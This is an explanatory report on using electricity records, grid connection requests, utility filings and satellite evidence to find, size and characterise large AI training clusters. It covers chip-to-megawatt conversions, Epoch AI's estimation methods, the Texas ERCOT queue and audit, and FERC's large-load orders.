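# Electricity and grid signatures of large AI training clusters

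## What electricity records can reveal about an AI cluster

An AI training cluster consists of many AI chips working together on one training job, at one site or several linked sites. The largest clusters draw as much electricity as a city. Epoch AI, in *What you need to know about AI data centers*, compares the demand of OpenAI's Stargate data centre in Abilene, Texas, with that of Seattle. A load that large leaves evidence outside the site, because its owner has to apply for a grid connection, a utility has to build lines and meter its use, and the grid operator has to match supply to demand. Someone without access to the site can use this evidence to look for a cluster, estimate its size, or check what others have claimed about it.

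Governments have their own reason to be interested in electricity records, because a rule on large training runs, whether in national law or a treaty, can be enforced only on clusters that the responsible authority knows about. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides checking such a rule into two tasks. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared computing complies with the rule and that no undeclared computing is taking place, in either known data centres or hidden ones. An undeclared cluster is one whose existence or use nobody has reported to the authority entitled to know of it. Electricity records are an obvious place to look for one, because a cluster cannot run without electricity.

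### Power and energy

A megawatt (MW) is a unit of power, the rate at which a site draws electricity. A megawatt-hour (MWh) is a unit of energy, the amount of electricity a site uses over a period. A site that draws one megawatt for one hour uses one megawatt-hour. A gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a million megawatt-hours.

A site's average power is its annual energy use divided by the 8,760 hours in a year. Epoch AI uses this calculation to convert Seattle's annual use of around 9 million MWh to an average of about 1 GW. The average doesn't show peak demand. A site that draws 1,000 MW all year has the same annual total as one that draws 2,000 MW half the time and nothing the rest, but the second needs a grid connection twice as large.

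Even specialist outlets sometimes confuse units of power and energy. The Tom's Hardware article *403 hyperscale US data centers used staggering 82 terawatts of electricity* was reporting consumption of 82 terawatt-hours in a year, or an average of about 9.4 GW. Taken literally as a measure of average power, the headline figure is nearly nine thousand times too high.

### From the power station to the chip

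Power stations feed high-voltage transmission lines, which carry electricity over long distances with small losses. Substations then lower the voltage for the local distribution networks that supply houses. A very large data centre usually connects at or near transmission voltage, often through its own substation. The utility meters the site at the point of interconnection, where the site's electrical system joins the public grid.

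On the site, transformers lower the voltage again. The current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), a bank of batteries and converters that keeps the servers running through an outage, and through a power supply in each rack of servers. Small regulators on the circuit boards then lower the voltage to less than one volt for the chips. Each step wastes some power. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids*, a review of the engineering literature by Mughees, Li and colleagues (2026), puts the losses at 2–3% in the site's distribution system, 2–4% in the UPS, 4–6% in the rack supplies and 8–12% in the regulators.

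Cooling also uses power. The usual measure of this overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is total site power divided by IT power, the electricity that the servers and network equipment draw. At a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2, the range that Mughees and colleagues assume, 9% to 17% of the site's energy never reaches the IT equipment. If a site with a PUE of 1.2 draws 100 MW at the point of interconnection, its IT equipment draws about 83 MW. After mid-range losses in the rack supplies and regulators, about 71 MW reaches the chips and the other components around them. All three figures describe the same cluster, so a figure in megawatts is hard to interpret without knowing which point in the power path it refers to.

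Some of a site's electricity may never cross the point of interconnection. With behind-the-meter generation, a customer produces and uses power on its own side of the utility meter, which registers only what the site draws from the grid. If a site uses 300 MW and its own gas turbines supply 200 MW, the meter reads 100 MW. Epoch AI notes that companies often power a data centre from both the grid and their own plants, and that the plan at Abilene was to start on gas turbines and add the grid connection later.

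Backup systems can also temporarily make a data centre's metered grid demand a poor measure of its computing activity. After a transmission fault in Northern Virginia on 22 July 2026, data centres there moved an estimated 3.9 GW of demand from the grid to their own backup supplies, according to Mughees and colleagues. Grid demand fell sharply, but servers on backup power could keep working.

### Who measures what, and how often

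Several parties measure electricity along this path, at very different speeds, and most of them keep the detailed readings to themselves. The arrangement in the United States looks roughly like this:

| Place | Who measures or records | What, and how often | Who normally has access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power station | Plant owner, reporting to the federal government | Capacity and status of generators, with monthly updates | Largely public |
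| Region or zone of the grid | Grid operator | Total demand, hourly in published data; control-room readings every few seconds | Public for the totals only |
| Transmission substation | Transmission owner | Voltage and current, many times a second where sensors exist | Grid companies |
| Point of interconnection | Utility | Energy in intervals of 15 minutes to an hour, added up for a monthly bill | Utility and customer |
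| UPS, rack and chip | Site operator | Power at each device, at speeds that vary with the equipment | Site operator |

Of the records held outside the operating company, the utility's meter data most directly measures a single site's electricity use. Published hourly demand data is much easier to obtain, but it covers whole regions or zones, where one campus is a small part of a total that also includes homes, offices and factories.

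The fast instruments at substations are mostly phasor measurement units (PMUs), time-stamped sensors that report voltage and current many times a second, and fault recorders, which capture fine detail when something goes wrong. Such recordings may not exist for a particular data centre. In May, NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, urged transmission owners to install recorders for computing sites, with continuous recording at low resolution and triggered recording at high resolution. Its alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), sets no sampling rates and does not oblige anyone to comply. Mughees and colleagues say that where several data centres sit close together, operators can measure the waveform at the point of interconnection but cannot in general tell which site contributes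 most to a disturbance.

Very little of this information is public for individual sites. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) requires annual sales reports from distribution utilities, as Senator Warren's office (2026) points out. But those surveys tend to sort customers only into residential, commercial, industrial and transport, according to Grist's *Data centers' electricity use is soaring*, so a data centre's consumption is counted in one of those broad totals. On 27 November 2026 EIA proposed an annual survey of every US data centre with an IT design capacity of 1 MW or more. Ten current racks of AI servers would reach that threshold, based on Epoch AI's figure of 100 kilowatts or more per rack.

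The survey will still be of little use for finding a particular site. Voltgrid News, in *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026), reports that EIA expects 1,400 respondents and would publish only aggregate results. It adds that the notice does not specify whether answering would be mandatory. Separately, the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, in *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026), reported that Congress passed a bill on 1 December directing EIA to include computing sites in Form 861, one of its existing electricity surveys. In November, Grist had described a bill of that name as still before the Senate, so the report needs confirming.

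In Texas, official records on data centres contain much more than the public can see. ERCOT, which runs most of the state's grid, sent developers a survey of more than 250 questions, and 95% of the projects in the audit responded. Individual answers stay confidential unless the developer agrees to release them. KEDT reported in *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) that, by 3 December 2026, only six of more than 400 projects had indicated that they were open to releasing their answers, and ERCOT had offered to publish the county instead of exact coordinates. Regulators will not name the projects that decline, so a site's absence from the published answers will not be evidence that it does not exist.

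### Training and inference

Training produces an AI model by having chips work through a very large body of data and adjust the model's internal numbers a little at a time. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests, and the same chips can do both. Mughees and colleagues describe training as running thousands of chips at or near full power for days or months. Meta's Llama 3 405B, for example, trained on 16,000 of NVIDIA's H100 chips. Hour by hour, training's power demand resembles a steady industrial load, but it may rise and fall within each second or so as the chips alternate between computing and synchronising. Power demand from inference varies with use, in daily and weekly cycles and irregular bursts.

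### Four questions that need different evidence

Someone who says that electricity data "show a training cluster" is claiming that a large load exists, that it has a certain size, that it is an AI cluster, and that the cluster is training. Each of these four claims needs different data, and proving one does not prove the next.

A cluster's existence is usually the easiest thing to establish. A large-load connection request, a customer's application to draw a stated number of megawatts, shows that somebody has a plan, but not that anything was built. Mughees and colleagues list speculative requests for projects that may never go ahead among the problems grid planners face. Confirming a working load requires a meter reading, or a rise in local demand with no other good explanation. The absence of such a rise doesn't rule out a cluster, since a site with its own turbines may take little from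 the grid.

An estimate of a cluster's size needs a figure in megawatts and a statement of what that figure measures. A connection's capacity is the most power a site can draw, and sites run below it. A Harvard-led study of 403 large US data centres had no meter readings, so it estimated consumption from capacity. According to Tom's Hardware, it multiplied each site's maximum capacity by the hours in a year and by an estimate of how hard such sites run. The average capacity was 39.9 MW, so the 403 sites would have used about 141 TWh at full power all year. The study's central estimate was 82 TWh, or 58% of that. ConsumerAffairs' *Large data centers used nearly 2% of U.S. electricity, Harvard-led study estimates* gives the study's range as 68 to 99 TWh, or roughly 48% to 70% of the full-power figure. Treating capacity as consumption would therefore give a result about 70% above the central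 estimate.

You can't tell from a site's total megawatts whether it is an AI cluster. Epoch AI puts an ordinary data-centre rack at about 10 kilowatts, a tenth of an AI rack. A hundred megawatts of IT power could therefore be a thousand AI racks, ten thousand conventional ones or a cryptocurrency mine, and the monthly bill would look the same. The Harvard-led team could not say how much of each site's electricity went to AI, and the senators who wrote to EIA in March 2026 asked it to start collecting that breakdown. For now, the best evidence tends to be paperwork. NERC wants grid planners to ask each customer what the facility is for, with AI training, inference, cryptocurrency mining and traditional computing as separate answers, and with percentages if the use is mixed. The answers would be valuable to anyone with access to them, but they are self-reported, and customers with something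 to hide are the least likely to answer accurately.

The hardest thing to establish from electricity records is whether a cluster is training. A flat hourly load suggests training and a daily cycle suggests inference, but this is weak evidence because one site may do both and many other industrial loads are also flat. The rise and fall in power as the chips synchronise is more distinctive, but hourly data average it out. If the cycle repeats once a second, each hourly value averages 3,600 cycles. An observer therefore needs sub-second measurements from the site or somewhere electrically close to it, or access to the operator's own records.

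A site's use can change while its building, grid connection and electricity bill stay much the same, so earlier findings about that use can go out of date. NERC wants planners to repeat their reliability studies when an owner converts a site to a significantly different use, such as turning a data warehouse or cryptocurrency mine into an AI training facility. Identifying whose job is running is a separate problem. Epoch AI, which tracks these sites closely, says outsiders often do not know for sure who is using the computers in a completed data centre.

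## Converting between chips and megawatts

The power that a cluster draws depends mainly on how many AI chips it holds and of what kind. An observer who knows both can estimate the site's power with one multiplication, or run the sum backwards to turn a figure in megawatts into a chip count:

site power = number of chips × server power per chip × PUE × average utilisation

Server power per chip is the rated power of a whole server divided by the number of AI chips in it, so it includes the server's ordinary processors, memory and fans. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* puts the AI chips' share of an AI data centre's power at about 40%, so an estimate based only on the chips' own ratings misses more than half the load. Multiplying by PUE adds cooling and conversion losses, and multiplying by average utilisation converts the site's maximum draw to its average draw.

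Utilisation here means power utilisation. AI engineers often use the same word for the share of a chip's theoretical computing speed that a job achieves, which is much lower. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives illustrative values of 40% for training and 20% for inference. A chip waiting for data still draws power, so putting 40% into the formula would give far too low an answer.

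### From chips to megawatts

NVIDIA's DGX H100 server holds eight H100 chips and has a power capacity of 10.2 kW, as Pilz and Heim (2023) note in *Compute at Scale*. That is 1.275 kW per chip, or about 128 MW of server power for 100,000 chips. Scher and Thiergart use nearly the same rate, about 6 MW for 5,000 H100s.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds 14% for IT equipment outside the AI servers, which brings the total to 145 MW. It then multiplies by a PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else. These are peak values, the ratio of the site's total capacity to its IT capacity. They are slightly higher than annual averages, such as Google's 1.09 across its data centres in 2025, because cooling uses the most power on hot days. The 100,000 H100s therefore need a site with a capacity of 174 to 203 MW.

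Average draw is lower still. Epoch AI says AI data centres typically average 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (2025) measured H100 servers and found that even computationally intensive training jobs averaged no more than 76% of rated power. A cluster that trains around the clock probably averages near the top of Epoch AI's range.

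SpaceX's S-1, the filing a US company makes before selling shares to the public, gives power figures for newer chips at Colossus 2, the Memphis data centre of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). As quoted in Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, it lists about 110,000 NVIDIA GB200 processors with roughly 210 MW of "compute power", then 110,000 GB300 processors with 220 MW. Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean server power, which works out at 1.9 kW per GB200 and 2.0 kW per GB300. If SpaceX meant the power of all IT equipment, the server figures would be about 12% lower.

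| | 100,000 H100s | 100,000 GB300s |
|---|---|---|
| Server power per chip | 1.275 kW | 2.0 kW |
| All servers | 128 MW | 200 MW |
| All IT equipment (14% more) | 145 MW | 228 MW |
| Site capacity (PUE of 1.2 to 1.4) | 174–203 MW | 274–319 MW |
| Average draw (60–80% of capacity) | 105–163 MW | 164–255 MW |

With mid-range values for PUE and utilisation, the H100 site averages 132 MW, close to the rated power of its servers alone, because the overheads and the idle time nearly cancel. Rated server power is therefore a fair first estimate of a site's average draw.

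The chip count can be ambiguous. NVIDIA uses "GB200" for a module with two AI chips, so 110,000 GB200s could mean 110,000 chips or 220,000. In Epoch AI's experience, industry sources usually mean single chips, and the power figures support that reading here. A standard rack holds 72 chips and draws more than 100 kW. If the filing counted single chips, each would draw 1.9 kW and the rack would draw 137 kW. If it counted modules, each chip would draw half as much and the rack would draw only 69 kW.

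### From megawatts to chips

Suppose a site draws 300 MW on average, all of it through the utility's meter, and nothing else is known about it. With the same ranges for PUE and utilisation, the formula gives these chip counts:

| Chip | Site averaging 300 MW | Site averaging 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 184,000–287,000 | 614,000–956,000 |
| GB300 | 117,000–183,000 | 392,000–609,000 |

An observer who doesn't know which type of chip the 300 MW site uses can only narrow the number of chips to between 117,000 and 287,000. Chip type contributes the most to that spread, a factor of 1.6, compared with 1.3 for utilisation and 1.2 for PUE. Learning the chip type would cut the overall uncertainty from a factor of 2.4 to about 1.6.

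Mistaking a capacity of 300 MW for an average of 300 MW would overstate the count by a further 25% to 67%.

Chip type matters even more for estimating how much computing a site can do. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one H100. Epoch AI calculates it from the chips' peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format that most of the largest training runs use, and counts an H100 as 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. NVIDIA's data sheet lists double that speed, but that figure applies only when the chip can skip part of the work. By Epoch AI's figures, a GB300 equals about 2.5 H100s, so the 300 MW site could have from 184,000 to 462,000 H100-equivalents, and the 1 GW site from 614,000 to 1.5 million.

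The range widens further when older and newer chips are included. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* describes a campus in Nebraska where every building has an estimated 79 MW of IT power, but computing capacity varies. The first building, which opened in April 2024, holds about 40,000 H100-equivalents. The third, which Epoch AI believes opened in June 2026, holds 111,000, and Epoch AI projects 401,000 for a fifth in 2028.

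### How Epoch AI sizes a site from outside

Epoch AI works mostly from public sources, without access to the utility's meter. It finds sites through company announcements, news reports and other databases, then checks satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or a factory. Cooling equipment is the most useful of these signs because nearly all the electricity a server uses becomes heat, and at AI power densities the equipment that removes it has to be outdoors.

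Analysts identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and measure features such as the number and diameter of the fans. A statistical model, which Epoch AI fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products, turns those features into a cooling capacity per unit. The rest is arithmetic:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Multiplying IT power by peak PUE then gives the site's total power.

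Epoch AI checked the model on one of the Omaha buildings, which has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each. The model gave 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit document listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW. This close match validates the estimate of cooling capacity but not Epoch AI's estimate of IT power, which is only 79 MW per building. Spare cooling and the towers' operating conditions could each explain part of that gap. Product specifications suggest that real cooling capacity can range from half to twice what the model predicts, depending on the operating point.

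When Epoch AI knows the number and type of chips, it uses the chip-based calculation instead and trusts the result more. It often has to infer the chips from what the owner was buying at the time, assuming a lag of one quarter between sale and installation. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, it would assume a mixture of two generations of TPU, Google's own AI chip. These inferences can change. An earlier Epoch AI table gave Omaha 65,000 H100-equivalents in November 2024, and the later site page gives 88,000 for the same date.

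Another check comes from the air-quality permits that American data centres normally need for their diesel generators, which list the generators' number and size. Developers often size the backup to carry the whole site at peak, so the generators' combined capacity is a rough guide to the site's. At the largest AI sites, however, backup increasingly covers much less than the full load. Permits also describe plans, which may change before construction. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates from different sources, ranging from 139 to 190 MW of total power per building, and settled on 147 MW.

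Epoch AI states that about 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site listed at 1,000 MW, the true figure would lie between roughly 710 and 1,400 MW four times out of five. Where Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the cooling model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of that figure. This range somewhat overstates the model's accuracy, since Epoch AI tuned the model on the same reference data, and some of the reference values were estimates.

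Misidentifying the equipment can cause a much larger error. Epoch AI initially mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers, and the cooling model gave an estimate of 1.5 GW, which is implausible for a building of that size. The model doesn't cover Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside even though one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

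Colossus 2 is the best public test of the approach. By 22 August 2025, SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, had counted 119 air-cooled chillers there and estimated their capacity at roughly 200 MW, enough for about 110,000 GB200s. Epoch AI counted 121 in a September image and also estimated 200 MW. The S-1 gave the same number of chips and 210 MW. These figures agree very closely, though Elon Musk's posts about the site may have informed the analysts' estimates.

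### The largest sites

At the end of November 2026 Epoch AI listed 99 AI data centres with a combined IT capacity of 15.7 GW and a total site capacity of 20.4 GW. These were the five largest by IT power:

| Site | Chip owner | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
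| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 676 | 770,000 | 1,139 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 | 1,209 |

These are estimates of capacity, and they go out of date quickly. On 27 November, Epoch AI estimated Colossus 2 at 946 MW, behind New Carlisle. Three days later, its estimate was 32% higher. The site can't have grown that much in three days, so the jump presumably reflects when Epoch AI revised its estimate. Anyone who compares its figures with grid data should check the date of the underlying evidence.

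The older figure shows how much such estimates depend on judgement. Epoch AI estimated at least 830 MW of server power from the chips in the S-1, then added the usual 14%. Its cross-checks gave about 850 MW of IT power based on the cooling equipment and about 900 MW based on the site's gas turbines. Both were below the published 946 MW but well within the stated error.

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* projects that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028, nearly twice the size of any site now running. Such dates often slip. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, published in November 2025 when its database launched, projected that Colossus 2 would pass 1 GW of total site power in February 2026. Epoch AI's later timeline shows only 490 MW of IT power in April and puts the 1 GW crossing around June.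 The forecast of the site's computing capacity in 2026 was closer, at 1.4 million H100-equivalents against the latest estimate of 1.475 million. Company announcements also call for caution. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found inconsistencies between announcements and visible activity at both sites it studied, xAI's Colossus in Memphis and Khazna's Ajman data centre in the United Arab Emirates.

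Epoch AI estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Sites below 100 MW are harder to find. A large load that is missing from the database could still be an AI cluster.

### Rising efficiency

Newer chips do more computing per watt, so the power needed for a given computation falls over time. Scher and Thiergart used an improvement rate of about 1.6 times a year, taken from Epoch AI. At that rate, the same computation would need 24% of the power after three years (1 ÷ 1.6³).

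Epoch AI's more recent estimate of efficiency growth is lower. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the efficiency of leading AI chips had doubled every two years, and Epoch AI still uses roughly 40% a year in 2026. At this rate, the same computation would need 36% of the power after three years, so a job that takes 300 MW today would take 109 MW, compared with 73 MW at the faster rate.

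The growth of the largest sites supports the slower figure. Epoch AI estimates that since mid-2024, the record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months and the record for computing capacity every seven. Over a year, power grows to 2.3 times its starting level and computing capacity to 3.3 times, so computing capacity per megawatt rises by about 43%.

Individual chips can be far from the trend. A GB300 does only about 1.6 times as much 8-bit computing per watt of server power as an H100, even though H100 servers were available in 2023 and the GB300s at Colossus 2 weren't running until 2026. Computing per watt rose much faster at Google's buildings in Omaha, by a factor of 2.8 in a little over two years. An existing cluster doesn't become more efficient until its owner replaces the chips.

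This trend weakens a reporting threshold that a regulator sets in megawatts, because new sites below it can do more computing each year. If computing per megawatt grows 40% a year, a site built three years from now just below a fixed 100 MW threshold could do 2.7 times as much computing as one built today.

### What megawatts leave open

Even an exact power figure doesn't reveal which type of chip a site uses. Amazon's New Carlisle site has 26% more IT power than Abilene but 20% less computing capacity, probably because Amazon fills its sites with its own Trainium chips. For the same reason, energy use over time sets only a loose limit on how much computing a site has done.

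Power data also can't show who is using a site. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* estimates 340 MW of IT power at SpaceXAI's older Memphis data centre. In May 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, signed an agreement to use all of the site's computing capacity, but this need not change how much power the site draws. At Colossus 2, Epoch AI lists three users: Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the coding-software company Cursor. The site's total power draw doesn't show how they divide the capacity, or whether one training job uses most of the chips.

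The purpose of a large load is just as uncertain, because cryptocurrency mines can match all but the largest AI clusters in size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites an EIA count of 137 mines in the United States with a combined capacity of about 10.3 GW, the largest reaching 500 MW. A steady load of 500 MW could be a mine or a cluster of 200,000 to 300,000 GB300s.

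## Searching connection requests and utility filings

Somebody has to ask for a cluster's power in writing long before the cluster draws any. The request sets off a series of other documents as the utility studies the load, plans lines and substations, signs a contract and adds the demand to its forecast. An observer who finds the early ones can learn of a site before there is anything to photograph. But early documents describe intentions, and the ones that name the customer are mostly confidential. In the United States the trail usually looks like this, though details differ from state to state:

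| Document | What it normally states | Who can read it | When it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection request | Megawatts, place, desired start date, applicant | Utility and grid operator; at most, the public gets totals | Often years before power flows |
| Grid study | Equipment the load would need, its cost and building time | Applicant, utility and grid operator | Months after the request |
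| Application for a substation, line or power station | Place, voltage, capacity, date needed; often no customer name | Public, with redactions | A year or more before power flows |
| Service contract | Customer, demand by year, minimum bill, length | Utility, customer and sometimes the state regulator; public copies are often redacted | Usually before major construction |
| Special tariff | Terms for every customer above a certain size | Public | At any time |
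| Load forecast | Expected demand by year and zone | Public | Usually every year |
| Sales statistics | Energy sold to broad classes of customer | Public | Months or more after power flows |

### The connection request

In Texas, a developer applies to the company that owns the transmission lines near the site, and the application then goes to ERCOT for review. As late as June 2026, a company only had to fill out an information form to get in line, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

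The queue grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to 226 GW in November 2025 (Latitude Media, 2025). ERCOT's chief executive told state senators that it was 410 GW in late March 2026 (Vegas (2026), in *ERCOT Update*). By late July it was 474 GW, about 90% of it for data centres, according to POWER's *Abbott Orders Full Audit of Texas Data Center Interconnection Queue* (2026). Actual demand hardly changed by comparison over the same 19 months. ERCOT's record peak, set on 22 July 2026, is 91 GW, less than 6 GW above the record set in August 2023.

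*Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026) reports that more than 1,800 projects were seeking connections in August, so the average request was for about 260 MW. Many requests are far larger. *Large Load Update* (Henry, 2026) lists 80 projects of more than 1 GW each when the queue held just over 200 GW. The article dates that count to October 2026, but a queue of that size fits October 2025. Epoch AI's list for the end of November 2026 has only two operating sites with more than 1 GW of IT power, so a request for a gigawatt is poor evidence that an exceptional cluster will be built.

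Some of the excess comes from duplicate requests. A developer who wants one 300 MW site may apply in four places and build wherever the connection comes first, which puts 1,200 MW in the queue for a single cluster. Other requests come from developers who have land, or hope to get it, but have no customer yet. These requests need not be dishonest, since a place in the queue has commercial value and it makes sense to take several when each costs almost nothing. Anyone who adds up requests will therefore count the same cluster more than once, and any single request may be for a site that the developer has already dropped in favour of another.

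The public cannot sort the real requests from the rest, because ERCOT publishes the queue as charts, broken down by project type, intended start date, transmission company and approval stage. White & Case's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue* (2025) includes the June 2025 version, which has five stages, from projects with no submitted studies to loads that ERCOT has observed in operation. An outsider can learn from these charts, for example, that a particular transmission company has a large amount of load due in 2028, but needs other evidence to link any of that load to a particular site.

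### Senate Bill 6 and the 2026 audit

Texas tried to clean up its connection queue with Senate Bill 6, which took effect on 20 June 2025 and covers loads of 75 MW or more. According to POWER, an applicant must show control of the site and make a financial commitment before ERCOT will study the project. The applicant must also disclose any on-site backup generation that could serve at least half of the site's demand, and whether it is pursuing a substantially similar request elsewhere in Texas.

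The duty to disclose other connection requests is useful, but the law covers only requests within the state. A developer applying in Dallas must disclose an application in Houston, but apparently not one in Ohio.

The financial commitment may deter speculation more than the disclosures do. Most projects that wanted a place in Batch Zero, ERCOT's first group study of large loads, had to put up $50,000 per megawatt by 24 July 2026, or $15 million for a 300 MW site, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Under the draft state rules, a developer that withdrew would pay the utility's costs and get back only 20% of the remainder, up to $3 million. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) says developers and legislators had pushed back on that cap and the regulator might soften it. Securing the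 entire queue at the same rate would take almost $24 billion. A payment is much better evidence of a serious project than a completed form, so an observer with access to ERCOT's files should look for payments first.

On 3 August 2026, before the group study could begin, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data-centre project in the connection process and paused approvals until it was complete. He cited the failure of some data centres to answer an earlier state survey of their power and water use. The audit applied to projects of any size and type, including cryptocurrency mines. Developers had to provide their projected peak and annual consumption, their plans for on-site power and, according to The National Law Review, clear documentation of all ownership and controlling interests. The ownership records may be the most useful part for finding an undeclared cluster, because they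 could link an unfamiliar company name to the firm behind it.

The audit has gaps. About 50 Texas counties lie outside ERCOT's region, including El Paso and parts of the Panhandle, and The National Law Review notes that projects there may fall outside the order. So may sites that generate all their own power and never connect to ERCOT's grid. The high response rate also makes the audit sound more complete than it is. ERCOT surveyed 465 projects, according to HPPR's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), about a quarter of the 1,800 seeking connections in August. Some of the others will be factories or other loads that the audit doesn't cover, but probably not all of them, since data centres make up 90% of the requested power.

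The public will not see much of the result either. ERCOT plans to release answers in January 2027 only from developers who consent, and it will not let them choose which answers to publish, according to KEDT. A developer willing to disclose energy use but not noise levels therefore has to release both or neither.

Approvals stopped in August because of a political decision, so the gap in the records does not reflect a fall in demand. On 21 September Abbott extended the freeze to environmental permits, including those for air pollution, which the state's environmental agency began issuing again in mid-November. By then he had lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who has promised her own moratorium after she takes office on 19 January. Mondaq advised developers in a hurry to consider ways of starting up without ERCOT's approval. If many do, the most urgent projects may be missing from the queue.

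### The study, and how other regions handle it

After a connection request is filed, engineers study what the grid would need to serve it. Outsiders can rarely read these studies, but they are a better guide to a project than the request because they specify a location on the network, a size and a list of equipment.

ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, has been studying projects one at a time. Vegas said this stopped working because whenever another project affected the same part of the grid, ERCOT had to discard its earlier results and restudy every affected project that wasn't already running. Old studies may therefore describe connections that nobody plans to build any more. Under the new process, ERCOT would study all pending requests together about every six months and reserve capacity for the ones it accepts, giving those projects a firmer claim on the grid than any in the old queue.

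PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to northern Illinois, learns of new load either through a request for transmission service or through a notice from an existing transmission customer, often the local utility, that it has more demand to serve. The local transmission owners may then do most of the studies. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, describes this process in its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026). Because the name on PJM's paperwork can be a utility's, searching it for Amazon or Meta may turn up nothing even when the load is there.

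FERC thinks PJM's rules are too vague. On 18 June 2026 it issued separate orders to the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction, telling each to justify how it treats large loads or propose changes. ERCOT received no order because its wholesale market lies outside interstate commerce. Holland & Knight (2026) notes that FERC did not adopt a single set of nationwide rules, so the outcome may differ by region.

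The findings in the PJM order are preliminary, and FERC gave PJM 60 days to respond, with a possible delay of up to 90 more. These are the parts that bear on evidence:

- FERC suggested defining a large load as a new commercial or industrial customer at one site with a peak of at least 50 MW and a connection above 69 kilovolts. Sites that share a connection with a power station come under separate rules.
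- PJM would have to explain why its rules are reasonable without a non-refundable fee, and without commitments that become more demanding as a study advances.
- It would also have to defend the lack of a duty to disclose substantially similar pending requests for the same customer. FERC's wording has no state limit, so it could cover the developer with one application in Ohio and another in Texas.
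- Studies should take no more than 60 to 90 days.

All of these disclosures would go to PJM or the transmission owners. FERC also left retail sales and the siting of data centres to the states, so a state commission's files will often remain the best place to look for a customer's name.

The Southwest Power Pool (SPP), which runs the grid in much of the Great Plains, already has some of what FERC wants. It treats a new load as high-impact from 50 MW at high voltage and from 10 MW at 69 kilovolts or below. A project that needs every study pays SPP about $335,000, made up of a non-refundable $10,000 application fee and $325,000 in study deposits. The security Texas requires for a 300 MW site is 45 times that amount, which may leave Texas with fewer speculative proposals on its list. SPP gets better measurements of the sites that are built, because it requires live data from each large load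 and a phasor measurement unit or similar device at the customer's expense.

### Lines, contracts and missing names

The first document the public can read is often a utility's application to build a substation, high-voltage line or power station. The utility usually has to ask a state commission for approval and explain why the project is needed. The application gives a location and a date, and its equipment list suggests the approximate load. Suppose a utility plans a dedicated substation with four transformers, each able to carry about 100 MW. Utilities normally allow for the failure of one, so the intended load is probably nearer 300 MW than 400 MW. If the developer is building in stages, the first-year load may be much smaller.

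A service contract would be better evidence still, because it commits the customer to pay. Many utilities now have special tariffs that charge very large customers a minimum bill regardless of how much power they use. Mondaq's *Texas Governor Directs A Halt On Data Center Permitting* (2026) advises Texas developers to prepare for such contracts. The tariffs are public but don't identify individual customers. The customer's name is in the contract, often with its demand year by year, but utilities tend to black out these details in the copies they file.

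Developers may hide the customer's name well before that stage. They commonly ask county officials and utility staff to sign non-disclosure agreements before telling them who the customer is, and they tend to apply through a company created for the one project, with a name that means nothing to outsiders. Neither practice shows that a site is suspicious, because companies do this to keep land prices down and hide their plans from competitors, and an ordinary warehouse developer might do the same. As a result, a search for a well-known company's name will miss many of its projects. It is usually more productive to search by place and size, then look up the unfamiliar company in the state's business register and compare its address and officers with those in other filings.

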